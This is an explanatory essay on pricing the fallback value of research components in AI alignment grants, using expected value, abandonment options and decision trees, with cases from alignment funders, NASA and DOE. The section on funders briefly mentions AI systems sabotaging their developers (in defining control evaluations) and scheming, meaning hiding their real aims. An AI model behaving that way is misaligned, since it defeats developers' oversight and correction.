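# Pricing the Fallback Value of Research Components in AI Alignment Grants

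## What fallback value is and how alignment grants are decided

AI alignment research studies how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Governments, charities and AI companies pay for much of it through grants, and the people who award them know that many of the plans they read will probably fail. A failed plan may leave nothing behind, or it may leave working software, a proof, or a group of people who have learned a good deal. Fallback value, or salvage value, is the worth of what remains when a research plan stops or fails. Funders have to decide how much of it to count when choosing between plans.

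Most of the tools for making that decision come from finance, decision analysis and the evaluation of public research. There is little sign that anyone has tested them on alignment grants.

### Agendas and their components

An *agenda* is a research plan for solving a stated alignment problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) catalogues the field's agendas and gives many of them a "theory of change", an account of how the work would prevent harm. A *component* is an intermediate product of an agenda, such as a theorem, a tool, a dataset, a benchmark or a trained team.

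Suppose a group wants a mathematical guarantee that an AI system running a power grid will never cause a blackout. One proposed approach to such guarantees has three parts. The specification defines which outcomes count as harmful, precisely enough for a computer to use. The world model describes how the grid responds to the AI system's actions. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that, under the world model, those actions never lead to an outcome the specification rules out. Without a specification, the verifier has nothing to check, and if the world model is wrong, the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the real grid. This approach is a *conjunctive agenda*, meaning that its main payoff requires every component to succeed. The *core payoff* is the value obtained if the whole agenda succeeds, including whatever the components are worth in that case. But grid engineers might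 use the world model to plan maintenance even if nobody finished the verifier, and the value of that use would be part of the agenda's *fallback value*.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the specification has a 60% chance of success, the world model 50% and the verifier 40%, and that these chances are independent. All three succeed 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), and all three fail 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). In the remaining 76% of cases, there is no guarantee but at least one component works. Assuming independence inflates this last figure, because one team often builds all the components on one underlying idea, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A component that works may also have no user. Even so, a funder who considers only the 12% chance of full success could be ignoring the most likely outcome.

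Real agendas are rarely this tidy. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI with money from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one part that tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, and a second that pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with another that checks them. The full system needs both parts, but the data-tracking part looks useful to anyone who trains a model on web text, even if the rest fails.

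An agenda can also depend on several premises all being true. Arb Research's summary of "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by training on their outputs, combines more than half a dozen assumptions, including that zero-shot deception is hard and that models learn roughly human concepts. A funder can pay someone to build a missing component or to test an assumption, but not to make the assumption true.

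### Products, knowledge and people

A failed agenda leaves behind three kinds of output, which behave differently enough that a single figure for "spillovers" loses more information than it conveys.

Usable products are the easiest form of fallback value to see. Arb Research's list of outputs for 2025 includes Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, and OpenUnlearning, a framework for research on removing dangerous knowledge from trained models. Other researchers can use either one even if alignment remains unsolved.

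Finding out that something does not work is also useful knowledge. Arb Research also list a paper in which Google DeepMind researchers reported negative results on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a neural network's internal activity into features that a person can interpret, and announced that they were giving the work lower priority. According to Open Philanthropy, sparse autoencoders were the most widely studied approach to that problem at the time, and in early 2025 it was already asking applicants to look beyond them. A negative result about a popular method could save many groups a lot of time, but only if the researchers publish it and other people then change what they work on. The result is worth much less if everyone had already reached the same conclusion.

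Trained people are the hardest of the three to credit to a particular grant. Manifund runs a programme in which individual experts give away small budgets. Its *Regranting in 2026* reports that four of them put up $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus grew, merged with another organisation, Resolution, and then won a $160 million grant. Manifund chose this success story while raising money, so it doesn't show how often small grants produce strong teams. Timaeus's agenda also had not failed. Still, the case shows that a team can be the most important thing an early grant pays for.

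### Expected value and the counterfactual

*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Write *p* for the chance that a conjunctive agenda fully succeeds, *C* for its core payoff, *F* for its average fallback value when it does not, and *K* for the cost. Then

expected net value = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *K*.

*C*, *F* and *K* need a common unit, and it helps to think of the cost *K* as the good that the same money would do in the funder's next-best grant. Take *p* = 0.12 from the example above and let *C* = 100, *F* = 5 and *K* = 14. The core payoff contributes 0.12 × 100 = 12, which is less than *K*, so a funder who ignores fallback value rejects the application. The fallback term adds 0.88 × 5 = 4.4, bringing the total to 16.4, which exceeds *K*. *F* counts only if the agenda fails, because *C* already includes the value of the components if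 it succeeds.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant. A funder has to measure both *C* and *F* against it. If another laboratory would have published the same benchmark six months later, the grant bought six months' use of the benchmark and nothing more. Suppose that half the leftovers in the example would have turned up anyway. *F* drops to 2.5, the fallback term to 2.2 and the total to 14.2, against a cost of 14. A grant that looked comfortable is now close to break-even, and nothing about the research has changed. (A component can also do harm, for instance by speeding up AI capabilities in general. *Net fallback value* is what is left after subtracting such harms.)

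### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives the most of the four funders described here. Its technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, which trains new alignment researchers. For its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy planned $40 million across 21 research areas and published a guide to what it wanted in each. The criteria mostly concern study design. Applicants who proposed a "control evaluation", which tests whether safeguards would stop an AI system from sabotaging its developers, had to describe the tasks, the protective measures and the team that would play the attacker. Open Philanthropy also invited "moonshots", entirely new agendas for aligning systems far more capable than people. Fallback value should matter a great deal for these projects, since most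 of them fail, but the requirement in Open Philanthropy's short description of the area is that applicants explain how the agenda would avoid or mitigate scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing managers describe their duty to donors as "maximising the expected impact" of the money. They are sending about $2.8 million of the balance to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through a new platform where several funders share evaluators. The platform's first round should distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due by 23 October 2026, according to its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. The remaining $0.9 million or so goes to the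 Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds has set up to fill a similar role, with grants typically below $150,000.

EA Funds calls the new fund "tolerant of failure" and expects most grants to return little or nothing, with an occasional huge success making up for the rest. This expected-value argument assumes that *F* is close to zero and *C* is enormous. That may be right for very small, very early projects, but EA Funds gives no figures on what the previous fund's unsuccessful grants left behind.

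Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, put numbers on their judgements. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that each evaluator draws up a marginal utility function for every application, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. Software then simulates how Tallinn might delegate his money among the evaluators. The 2025 round ended with $34.33 million in recommendations, about 86% of it for AI according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. An evaluator could easily build fallback value into one of these utility curves, but outsiders can't tell from the dollar amounts the fund publishes whether anyone did.

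The Survival and Flourishing Fund also works in stages. Applicants can receive a Speculation Grant, usually small, before the full evaluation, and in 2025 an approved request for one was the way to guarantee a place in the round. For some organisations, the early grant exceeded the evaluators' eventual recommendation, by $0.59 million in total. The fund's call for its 2026 round repeats the arrangement, with $10–20 million for the main track alone.

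UK AISI's Alignment Project is the most formal of the four. Its first round drew more than 800 applications, of which UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, from a pot that had grown to £27 million with contributions from governments, charities and companies. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria, which do not include expected value: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionable" outputs, and a team likely to deliver. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears if the grantee submits milestone reports, and at the end its staff check whether the project has met "all agreed outcomes". The guidance has no rule for a project that meets half of them. Paying by instalments is also different from deciding at each instalment whether the project still deserves the next one. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now carries a notice that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although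 UK AISI expects to run other academic grants.

None of the four appears to publish an estimate of fallback value, for a single grant or for a portfolio. UK AISI's guidance, the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's account of its 2025 process contain no such figure. Grantmakers may well discuss fallback value in private, so the missing figure is weak evidence about what they think. The closest published criterion is from a smaller body, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers plan to continue part-time. In *Our grantmaking process*, ARM Fund's managers compare themselves to venture capitalists and count a grant's "information value", meaning what it teaches them and other funders about where to give next. This covers one kind of fallback value, knowledge, and the managers attach no figure to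 it.

### Two cases from practice

Individual donors sometimes say more about their reasons. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and explained why in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He thought that some of the research it supports had "a low chance of paying off", but he funded it partly because the work might prove critical if mainstream approaches fail. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly justifies the company's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project on the grounds that some research should still matter if today's dominant methods do not scale.

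In this argument, Kidd and OpenAI are both talking about what a project would be worth if it succeeded and other people's agendas failed, which belongs in the core payoff rather than the fallback value. Kidd's second reason is closer to an argument about fallback value, because researchers whose theory comes to nothing have still had the training. He wanted PIBBSS to develop "Connectors", researchers who link abstract theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of work, and he put the ideal training time at 12 to 24 months.

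Kidd did not quantify any of this, and he admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research. He also called his donation "not very counterfactual", given PIBBSS's large budget and track record. He therefore gave only the project's minimum, which left other donors time to consider it and allowed him to give more later. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had led it until shortly before, replied that she had not been entirely happy with its concrete research outputs in the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theoretical threads lead to nothing tangible because no experiments guided them. Such research may leave very few usable products, even if it trains people.

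The Survival and Flourishing Fund later recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS in its 2025 round, nearly all of it as a pledge to match outside donations. Evaluators in one track recommended $1,002,000 of that and those in the main track $12,000, although the two groups recommended similar totals across all applicants. They may have disagreed about the chance of success, the value of success, the fallback value or the need for more money, but the published figures do not separate these possibilities.

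Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, once described a plan with a more definite fallback. The first step was to find an algorithm, or at least algorithmic ideas, that would work in practice and that AI companies could adopt immediately. The second was to get companies to adopt it by publishing the ideas, advising the companies and helping people who were pressuring them. If adoption proved hard, he thought, the field would still be much better off with a proposal that its members agreed on and could argue for, and companies that took the problem seriously would know what to do. Christiano thus specified both the component with fallback value, the agreed proposal, and who would use it, but only for the case where the algorithm exists and companies do not adopt it. If the search for an algorithm fails, there is no proposal and this fallback is worth nothing. Much of its value also depends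 on companies adopting the algorithm later, which is the plan's core payoff with a delay and a lower probability.

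## Valuing a research grant that can be stopped partway

The formula *pC* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *K* treats a grant as a single upfront payment, but research can usually be funded in stages. In Christiano's plan, the campaign to persuade AI companies to adopt an algorithm didn't need funding until somebody had found one. A funder who pays for the search first still has the campaign money if the search fails. The formula leaves this out, so it undervalues grants that a funder can stop partway.

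A *real option* is economists' term for the right, but not the obligation, to make a decision about a project once more information is available. The option's value includes the project's fallback value, because that is what remains if the project is stopped.

### Financial options and real options

A stock option is a contract that gives its owner the right to trade a share at a fixed price. A call option is the right to buy, and a put option is the right to sell. If the owner of a put has a fixed price of $50 and the share falls to $30, they can sell at $50 and gain $20. If the share rises to $60, the owner doesn't use the option. The payoff is max(50 − share price, 0), where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

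Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977, according to *Real Options Analysis* (Borison, 2005). Myers noticed that a company's opportunities to grow resemble call options, because a small outlay now can buy the chance to make a large investment later. *Real Options* (Çetinkaya and Thiele, 2014), a survey of the field, lists several other kinds, including options to delay a project, change its scale or switch what it produces. The kind that matters most for fallback value is the *abandonment option*, the right to stop a project and keep whatever its components are then worth. It works like a put option on a share, with the project in place of the share and the fallback value in place of the fixed sale price. A project with a chance to stop before each step contains a series of abandonment options.

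Economists were studying abandonment a decade before Myers named the field. The earliest article on abandonment value listed in *The Role of the Abandonment Option in Strategic Capital Allocation* (Ribeiro and Costa-Filho, 2022) is by Robichek and Van Horne. They wrote in 1967 about its place in capital budgeting, which is how a company decides which projects to pay for. Dyl and Long published a comment in 1969, and Robichek and Van Horne replied. Bonini wrote about investment "with abandonment options" in 1977, the same year as Myers's paper. The two lines of work had met by 1980, when Kensinger wrote a working paper that applied option pricing theory to the decision to abandon a project. Myers and Majd wrote a working paper in 1983 on using the theory to calculate abandonment value, and published another paper on the subject in 1990.

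Not every project comes with an option to abandon it. Çetinkaya and Thiele reproduce a 1997 survey in which Busby and Pitts asked finance officers how often their capital projects offered various kinds of flexibility. Abandonment was the rarest kind, and 49% of respondents said that at most a fifth of their projects offered it. A research funder has this option only if the grant agreement lets it stop funding the project partway and it still holds the money for the later work.

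### The two-stage formula

The group from the earlier example wants a mathematical guarantee about an AI system running a power grid. If the specification already exists, the agenda needs only component A, the world model of the grid, and component B, the verifier. The funder pays for A in stage 1. If A works, the funder reviews the prospects for B and decides whether to pay for stage 2.

The two stages cost *I*₁ and *I*₂. A succeeds with probability *q*, and once A exists, B succeeds with probability *p*. *V* is the core payoff, and *S* is the fallback value of A. For simplicity, we assume that B is worth nothing without A and that a failed stage 1 produces nothing of value.

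The way to value a staged project is to start at the end and work backwards. Suppose A has succeeded and the review is finished. If the funder stops, it keeps *S*. If it continues, it pays *I*₂ and gets *V* with probability *p*. Otherwise it is left with A, which is worth *S*. The value of continuing is therefore

*C* = −*I*₂ + *p*·*V* + (1 − *p*)·*S*.

A sensible funder picks whichever is larger, so its position at the review is worth max(*S*, *C*). Before the grant starts, though, the funder doesn't know what the review will reveal about *p*. It has to average over the possible findings, which gives E[max(*S*, *C*)], where E stands for the expected value. The review takes place only if A succeeds, which happens with probability *q*, and stage 1 costs *I*₁ in any case. Putting these together:

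grant value = −*I*₁ + *q*·E[max(*S*, −*I*₂ + *p*·*V* + (1 − *p*)·*S*)].

A funder who first averages *p* and then makes one decision for all cases gets max(*S*, E[*C*]), which is never larger than E[max(*S*, *C*)] and is often smaller. The difference is the benefit of deciding after the review instead of before it.

It also helps to split the maximum in two:

max(*S*, *C*) = *C* + max(*S* − *C*, 0).

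If continuing is better, *C* is larger than *S*, so the last term is zero and both sides equal *C*. If stopping is better, the last term is *S* − *C* and both sides equal *S*. The first part of the split is the value of a funder's commitment to continue whatever the review finds. The second part, max(*S* − *C*, 0), is the abandonment option, which has the same form as the put's payoff.

The formula already contains *S*, so a funder who uses it has no need for a separate fallback term. This differs from a scheme that Çetinkaya and Thiele describe, in which van Putten and MacMillan add up a project's net present value, an adjusted option value and an abandonment value, the last to capture what they call the "benefit of failure". (Net present value is the sum of a project's expected receipts minus its costs, with later amounts discounted.)

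### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. One unit is the good that $100,000 would do in the funder's next-best grant. Stage 1 costs 4 and produces A with probability 0.4. Reviewers then put B's chance of success at either 45% or 5%, and the two estimates look equally likely before the grant. Stage 2 costs 10. A and B together are worth 100, and A alone is worth 6.

A funder who ignores fallback value and always pays for both stages spends 14 for a 10% chance (0.4 × 0.25) of 100, an expected value of −4. In 60% of cases, the stage 2 money is wasted because A has already failed and the verifier has no world model to work with. Stopping in those cases saves 10 with probability 0.6, which adds 6 and raises the grant's value to 2.

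The review also lets the funder save money by stopping after a bad finding. Stage 2 is then worth −10 + 0.05 × 100 = −5, while stopping is worth zero. After a good finding, stage 2 is worth −10 + 0.45 × 100 = 35, so the funder continues. With the option to stop, the grant is worth −4 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 0) = 3.

With the fallback value of 6 included, continuing after a good review is worth −10 + 45 + 0.55 × 6 = 38.3. After a bad review, continuing is worth −10 + 5 + 0.95 × 6 = 0.7, but stopping is worth 6. The whole grant is therefore worth −4 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 38.3 + 0.5 × 6) = 4.86. A funder who counts the fallback value but continues after a bad review gets 0.7 instead of 6, which lowers the total to 3.8. The difference, 0.4 × 0.5 × (6 − 0.7) = 1.06, is the value of the option to abandon the grant at the review.

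| Funder's policy | Value with no fallback | Value with a fallback of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay for both stages | −4 | −2.2 |
| Stop if A fails | 2 | 3.8 |
| Stop if A fails or the review is bad | 3 | 4.86 |

The right to stop is worth about 7 in either column, while the fallback value adds less than 2 in any row. Under the best policy, A succeeds without B in 31% of cases, and 31% of 6 is 1.86, the difference between 3 and 4.86. These proportions depend on the numbers chosen. A funder could make the fallback look much more important by choosing a larger *S*, so the method for estimating *S* matters a great deal. But a funder with a conjunctive agenda and only an afternoon to spend should probably look for a good stopping point before estimating the fallback value.

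As with a single payment, fallback value can still determine whether a borderline grant is worth funding. If stage 1 cost 8 instead of 4, the best policy would be worth −1 without the fallback and 0.86 with it.

A plain net-present-value calculation assumes a rigid plan, in which the funder commits to both stages from the outset. According to Pennings and Lint (1997), for that calculation to agree with a real-options analysis of a research project, market and technical uncertainty must both be close to zero, and the company must be able to undo its investment and recover the money. No research grant comes close to meeting these conditions.

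### When to pay for stage 2

Suppose A works, and the grantee asks for the stage 2 money. The grantee points out that A is already useful, so the project will have something to show even if B fails. That is true, but it isn't a reason to fund stage 2, because A is useful whether or not stage 2 is funded.

The funder should continue if *C* is larger than *S*. Writing this out gives −*I*₂ + *p*·*V* + (1 − *p*)·*S* > *S*, and taking *S* from both sides leaves

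*p*·(*V* − *S*) > *I*₂, or *p* > *I*₂ / (*V* − *S*).

With no fallback value, the threshold is 10/100, so B needs at least a 10% chance of success. With a fallback of 6, the threshold rises to 10/94, or about 10.6%, which makes stage 2 slightly harder to justify. The funder keeps A whether or not it continues, so success with B would raise the value of its holdings from 6 to 100, a gain of 94 rather than 100. The 4 units spent on stage 1 don't appear in the condition because no decision at the review can recover them.

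Fallback value therefore makes a project more attractive to start but, after stage 1, a little less attractive to continue. A funder who counts it in the project's favor both times will get the later decision wrong.

The threshold rises further if continuing reduces the value of what the funder already has. Suppose the team would delay releasing its world model until the verifier was ready. By then other groups would have built their own world models, so A would be worth only 3 if B failed. Continuing would then put 3 units at risk on top of the 10 it costs, raising the threshold to 13/97, or 13.4%. The funder can avoid this by having the team release A before stage 2 begins.

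Leftovers that stage 2 would create do count in favour of continuing. If a failed attempt at B would still produce a tool worth 2, the funder is in effect paying 8 for its chance at the larger prize, and the threshold falls to 8/92, or 8.7%. So when an applicant cites fallback value in a request for more money, the funder needs to know whether the product already exists or would come only from the next stage.

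### How much a review is worth

In the example, the abandonment option is worth 1.06 before the grant begins, all of it due to the review. Once A has succeeded, the review is worth 2.65 (half of 5.3), or $265,000, which is the most the funder should pay for it. That would buy a lot of expert time, but the review is worth this much only if the experts can tell the two situations apart.

Suppose the experts give the right verdict 90% of the time. After a bad verdict, there is a 10% chance that B's prospects are good, so B succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 9%. That is below the threshold of 10.6%, so the funder still stops, but the option's value falls from 1.06 to about 0.31. If the experts are right only 80% of the time, B's chance of success after a bad verdict is 13%. The funder should then continue whatever the verdict, which makes the review worthless. The review has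 value only if the experts are right more than about 86% of the time, which is a demanding standard for predictions about unfinished research.

The option's value also depends on how far apart the possible findings are. If B's average chance is still 25% but the review will put it at either 30% or 20%, both findings are above the threshold, so the funder continues either way and the option is worth nothing. If the possible findings are 50% and zero, the option is worth 2. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, argues that companies likewise benefit from risk about a policy's underlying value, because they can abandon the policy if it turns out to be unprofitable. He argues that noise in the cash flows is bad for them because it makes it harder to learn when to abandon. In a research grant, the equivalent of noise would be a milestone that good and bad projects are about equally likely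 to reach, such as a workshop paper or a demonstration on an easy case. Stage 1 is useful if it ends with a result that would look different if B were hopeless.

All this assumes that the funder has another use for the stage 2 money and will stop the grant when stopping is worth more than continuing, which is harder to do in practice than in a formula.

### Why a funder cannot borrow a market price

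The well-known formulas for pricing options, especially the one that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, can't be applied directly to a research grant. They assume that the underlying asset is traded in a market, and a research project isn't.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 next month, and the interest rate is zero. A call option to buy the share at $100 next month will pay either $20 or nothing. An investor can get the same payoffs by borrowing $60 and buying two-thirds of a share. Next month the two-thirds will be worth $80 or $60, which leaves $20 or nothing after repaying the loan. This costs the investor $6.67 upfront ($66.67 for the shares, less the $60 loan), so the option must also cost $6.67. At any other price, traders could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the more expensive one.

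This calculation does not use the probability that the share will rise. Çetinkaya and Thiele call that a key feature of the method. It is appealing because people who disagree completely about that probability can still agree on the price. But the method works only because someone can buy and sell the share.

Most real projects have no such share. *Valuing Oil Properties* (Smith and McCardle, 1998) separates *market uncertainties*, which an investor can cancel out by trading, from *private uncertainties*, which an investor can't. The price of oil is a market uncertainty because there are futures contracts on it. The rate at which a particular field will produce is a private one because no security's payout depends on it. Whether a team can build a verifier is almost entirely a private uncertainty. Analysts who lack a matching asset sometimes use a portfolio whose returns are highly correlated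 with the project's, but it is hard to think of one for a theorem. Shares in AI companies go up and down for many reasons, and the effect of progress on a proof checker for power grids would probably be too small to detect.

In place of a market price, the funder uses a *decision tree*, a diagram of a project's choices and chance events in the order they occur. The funder assigns its own probability to each chance branch and a value to each end point. It then works backwards, taking the probability-weighted average at each chance event and the highest value at each of its own choices. The two-stage formula expresses a small decision tree in one line.

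Smith and Nau (1995), in *Valuing Risky Projects*, showed that option pricing and decision analysis must give consistent results when both are applied correctly, so decision analysis is an adequate substitute for option pricing here. They also showed how to combine the two, using market prices for risks an investor can trade away and decision analysis for the rest. In the version that Smith and McCardle apply to oil, the analyst first uses subjective probabilities to value the private risks in each possible state of the market, then weights those states by the probabilities that market prices imply, and finally discounts at the risk-free rate, which is the interest rate on a safe loan. When no relevant market exists, the middle step is unnecessary, and Smith (1999), in *Much Ado About Options?*, recommends simply discounting the expected value at the risk-free rate. At 5% a year, a core payoff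 of 100 that arrives in two years is worth about 91 today. The worked example leaves out this discounting, which slightly overstates the value of slow projects.

Smith, a decision analyst, was writing for colleagues who suspected that real options were their own subject "dressed in new clothes". Their suspicion was reasonable, because decision analysts have modelled later choices since the 1960s. In a classic textbook problem, for example, an oil prospector can gather information about a site before deciding whether to drill. But Smith admitted that in practice analysts often forgot about later choices and built models with detailed costs and a single decision at the start. The alignment funders' published criteria similarly include little about what the funder would do halfway through.

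Celiktas (2016), in *Real Options in Defense R&D*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, likewise argues for decision trees over option pricing formulas in military research. He worked through three simple cases based on American defence programmes, including an unmanned submarine-tracking vessel that the government could abandon, and found that adding an option raised the value of the project. This result was almost guaranteed, because max(*S*, *C*) is never smaller than *C*, which means a free right to stop cannot lower a project's value on paper. The cases illustrate the calculation, but they are not evidence that agencies which use it fund better research.

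No market supplies the probabilities in a decision tree, so the funder has to choose them. Two funders with different beliefs will get different values, and no trading will correct either one. The answer can also be very sensitive to how much uncertainty the analyst assumes. Smith (2005), in *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems*, reworked another team's example, in which the part-owner of an oil project could carry on, buy out its partner or sell its own share after five years. The other team had put the project's volatility at 46.6% a year, which made the right to choose worth about $40 million. Smith argued that their method overstated the uncertainty and re-estimated the volatility at 25.5%, which cut the option's value by about half. In a research grant, the corresponding assumption is the gap between the 45% and the 5%. If a funder invents that gap, most of the value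 it calculates for the option to abandon the grant at the review is invented too.

### Two applications: Westinghouse and NASA

The two closest applications of these methods to research funding come from a manufacturer's laboratory and a government grant programme, and neither involved AI alignment.

*Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis* (Perdue, McAllister and colleagues, 1999) describes a process for the Westinghouse Science and Technology Center, the research arm of the American electrical company where Perdue worked. The process combined option pricing with decision analysis to value a project's technical and commercial uncertainty and the freedom to change course. The centre tried it on 13 early-stage research projects, then extended it to its whole portfolio. Perdue and colleagues report that an options perspective can lead to "radically different"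 decisions from those under the standard net-present-value rule, and that the process can be cost-effective even for small, decentralised research groups.

The extension to the whole portfolio is the most encouraging part for a grantmaker, since it suggests that the pilot took a manageable amount of work. To find out whether the different decisions were also better, Westinghouse would have had to compare the later results of projects that it chose in the two ways. Market prices can help value commercial risks like Westinghouse's, but a funder of alignment theory would rely almost entirely on the decision-analysis half of the process.

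NASA is a closer match because it gives grants and has goals other than profit. Its Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small companies to develop technology in two phases. Phase 1 lasts about six months and, from 2011, paid up to $125,000. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and paid up to $750,000. Between 2009 and 2015, NASA received 8,499 proposals for Phase 1 and selected 1,926. It then selected 674 projects for Phase 2, about 35% of the number selected for Phase 1.

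Belz, Eckhause and colleagues (2021), in *A Real Options Approach to Project Selection*, used these records to model the whole portfolio. NASA rates the maturity of a technology on a nine-point scale, from basic principles at level 1 to successful use in a mission at level 9. They estimated from past awards how likely a project was to move from one level to another in each phase. They then scored each finished project by multiplying four weights, which were based on the number of levels it had climbed, the level it reached, its rank among similar proposals, and the size of the company. A project that climbed from level 2 to level 5 and ranked in the second-best tenth of its group would score 1.25 × 1.5 × 0.9 × 1.0, or about 1.69. The model selects the set of projects with the highest expected total score within the budget.

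The problem can't be solved exactly in practice, because nine levels and about 1,000 proposals give 9¹⁰⁰⁰ possible Phase 1 outcomes, and the best Phase 2 choice for any one project depends on how all the others did. Belz and colleagues therefore planned Phase 2 around the expected number of projects at each level. This shortcut is probably reasonable for large numbers of similar projects, but it would work poorly for an alignment funder with a dozen very different grants. That funder could instead draw the decision trees one by one.

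They compared three cases. The base case kept Phase 1 at its historical 32% of the budget and scored 288. A version that favoured companies with ten or fewer employees scored 283 but funded about 65% more of them through both phases. The last version put no constraint on how the budget was split between the phases. It scored 327, about 13% above the base case, and 173 projects completed both phases, up from 152. The money for this came from funding fewer Phase 1 projects, 225 instead of 436.

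Belz and colleagues conclude that NASA's existing arrangement is reasonable and fairly close to the best available. But they calibrated the model to reproduce the pattern of NASA's actual awards, so this conclusion is not surprising. They also caution that their weights may differ from NASA's own priorities. Every version of the model includes the choice at the end of Phase 1, so comparing the versions does not measure how much that choice is worth.

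The most important number in the model for fallback value is the zero that a project adds to the score if NASA drops it after Phase 1, however far it got. Belz and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they could add a residual value for dropped projects. They mention that a company may learn from a failure, and that an agency may restart a project later.

Valuing dropped projects at zero has a large effect on the version with the flexible budget. The funder drops 284 projects after Phase 1 in the base case but only 52 in the flexible version. If dropped projects are worthless, having 232 fewer of them doesn't lower the flexible version's score. But that version leads by just 39 points, so the base-case portfolio would overtake it if each dropped project were worth more than about 0.17 points (39 ÷ 232). That is only about 9% of the average value of a completed project in the base case,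 which is about 1.9 points. With a realistic value instead of zero, the model's best portfolio would probably include more first stages than the 225 in its flexible version.

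## Estimating what a component is worth on its own

The power-grid example used a fallback value of 6 units, or $600,000, for the world model without justification. To estimate such a value, a funder can name the product, list its potential users, and estimate how likely they are to adopt it, how much it would benefit them over their next-best alternative, and how much sooner they would get it because of the grant. Evaluators of American energy research have used versions of all these steps. Finding the data to apply them to alignment grants is harder.

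### From a product to a number

The product should be something the grantee could hand to a stranger. "A better understanding of grid safety" doesn't qualify, but an open-source simulator of a regional grid, checked against records of past blackouts, does. The description also has to match what would exist if the agenda failed. If the team plans to write the documentation only after the verifier works, the fallback product is an undocumented prototype.

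Suppose eight research groups test AI systems on infrastructure tasks and could use the simulator. Naming the groups is more useful than citing "the AI safety community" because the funder can ask each one whether it would use the simulator. An electricity company might want it too, but an alignment funder values a dollar saved by an electricity company less than a dollar saved by an alignment group, so this estimate leaves the company out to keep the units consistent.

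Each group has, say, a 50% chance of adopting the simulator if it works. (This excludes the chance that it works, which is already in the two-stage formula as *q*.) The National Academies' *Guidance on Prospective Benefits Evaluation*, written for reviewers of energy research, lists questions that help with this step, including how long the need will last and whether the product depends on other technologies. Both matter for alignment tools, because a tool for inspecting a model's internal activity is useless to a group without access to the model, and a tool built for this year's models may not work on next year's. The guidance also separates the chance that people will use a technology from the speed at which its use spreads. Speed matters because eight groups that adopt the simulator in its first month get more out of it than eight that adopt it gradually over two years.

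The groups could otherwise adapt an existing simulator. If that takes $150,000 of staff time a year and the new one takes $50,000, the benefit is $100,000 a year for each group, or 1 unit. Finally, suppose another team would have released an equivalent simulator 18 months later. The estimate is then

*S* = 8 groups × 0.5 × 1 unit a year × 1.5 years = 6 units.

The same steps work for other kinds of output, but the numbers are harder to find. The users of a negative result are the groups that would otherwise have tried the method, and their next-best alternative is to test it themselves. For a trained team, the funder has to estimate what its members would have learned in the jobs they would otherwise have taken.

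This sort of multiplication is easy to abuse. An enthusiastic applicant could raise each of the four inputs by a quarter without claiming anything absurd, and the estimate would go from 6 to 14.6.

### The 2001 review of American energy research

The most thorough precedent is *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Congress wanted to know what the country had gained from the Department of Energy's research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels, which had cost about $22.3 billion since 1978.

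The committee sorted benefits by type (economic, environmental or security) and by how certain the benefits were. *Realized benefits* come from finished technologies that are in commercial use or ready for it. *Options benefits* come from finished technologies that people don't use under current conditions but might plausibly use later. *Knowledge benefits* are all the others.

| Economic and policy conditions | Technology developed | Development in progress | Development failed |
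|---|---|---|---|
| Will favor commercial use | Realized | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Might come to favor it | Options | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Will not favor it | Knowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge |

Indirect coal liquefaction, a way of making liquid fuel from coal, was one technology with options benefits. It might be profitable if oil stayed well above $30 or $40 a barrel. An options benefit resembles a real option because someone can decide later whether to use the technology. Unlike the abandonment option, which applies to a project that is still running, it belongs to a finished product.

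A failed project could have only knowledge benefits, no matter how favorable the market was. The department spent $1.02 billion, in 1999 dollars, on magnetohydrodynamics, which generates electricity by passing very hot gas through a magnetic field. According to the National Research Council, the program produced no direct benefits and only limited knowledge benefits. It probably had no options value either, because it ended before the technology was fully developed.

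An alignment funder who adopted this table would have to decide whether "the technology" means the whole agenda or a single component. If it means the agenda, everything a failed agenda leaves behind is a knowledge benefit, so a working simulator is classified the same way as an abandoned idea. If it means the component, a finished simulator with users waiting for it has realized benefits even though the agenda failed, and a verifier that regulators might one day require has options benefits. Classifying by component is better for estimating fallback value, because the funder can then estimate the simulator's value without having to estimate the abandoned idea's.

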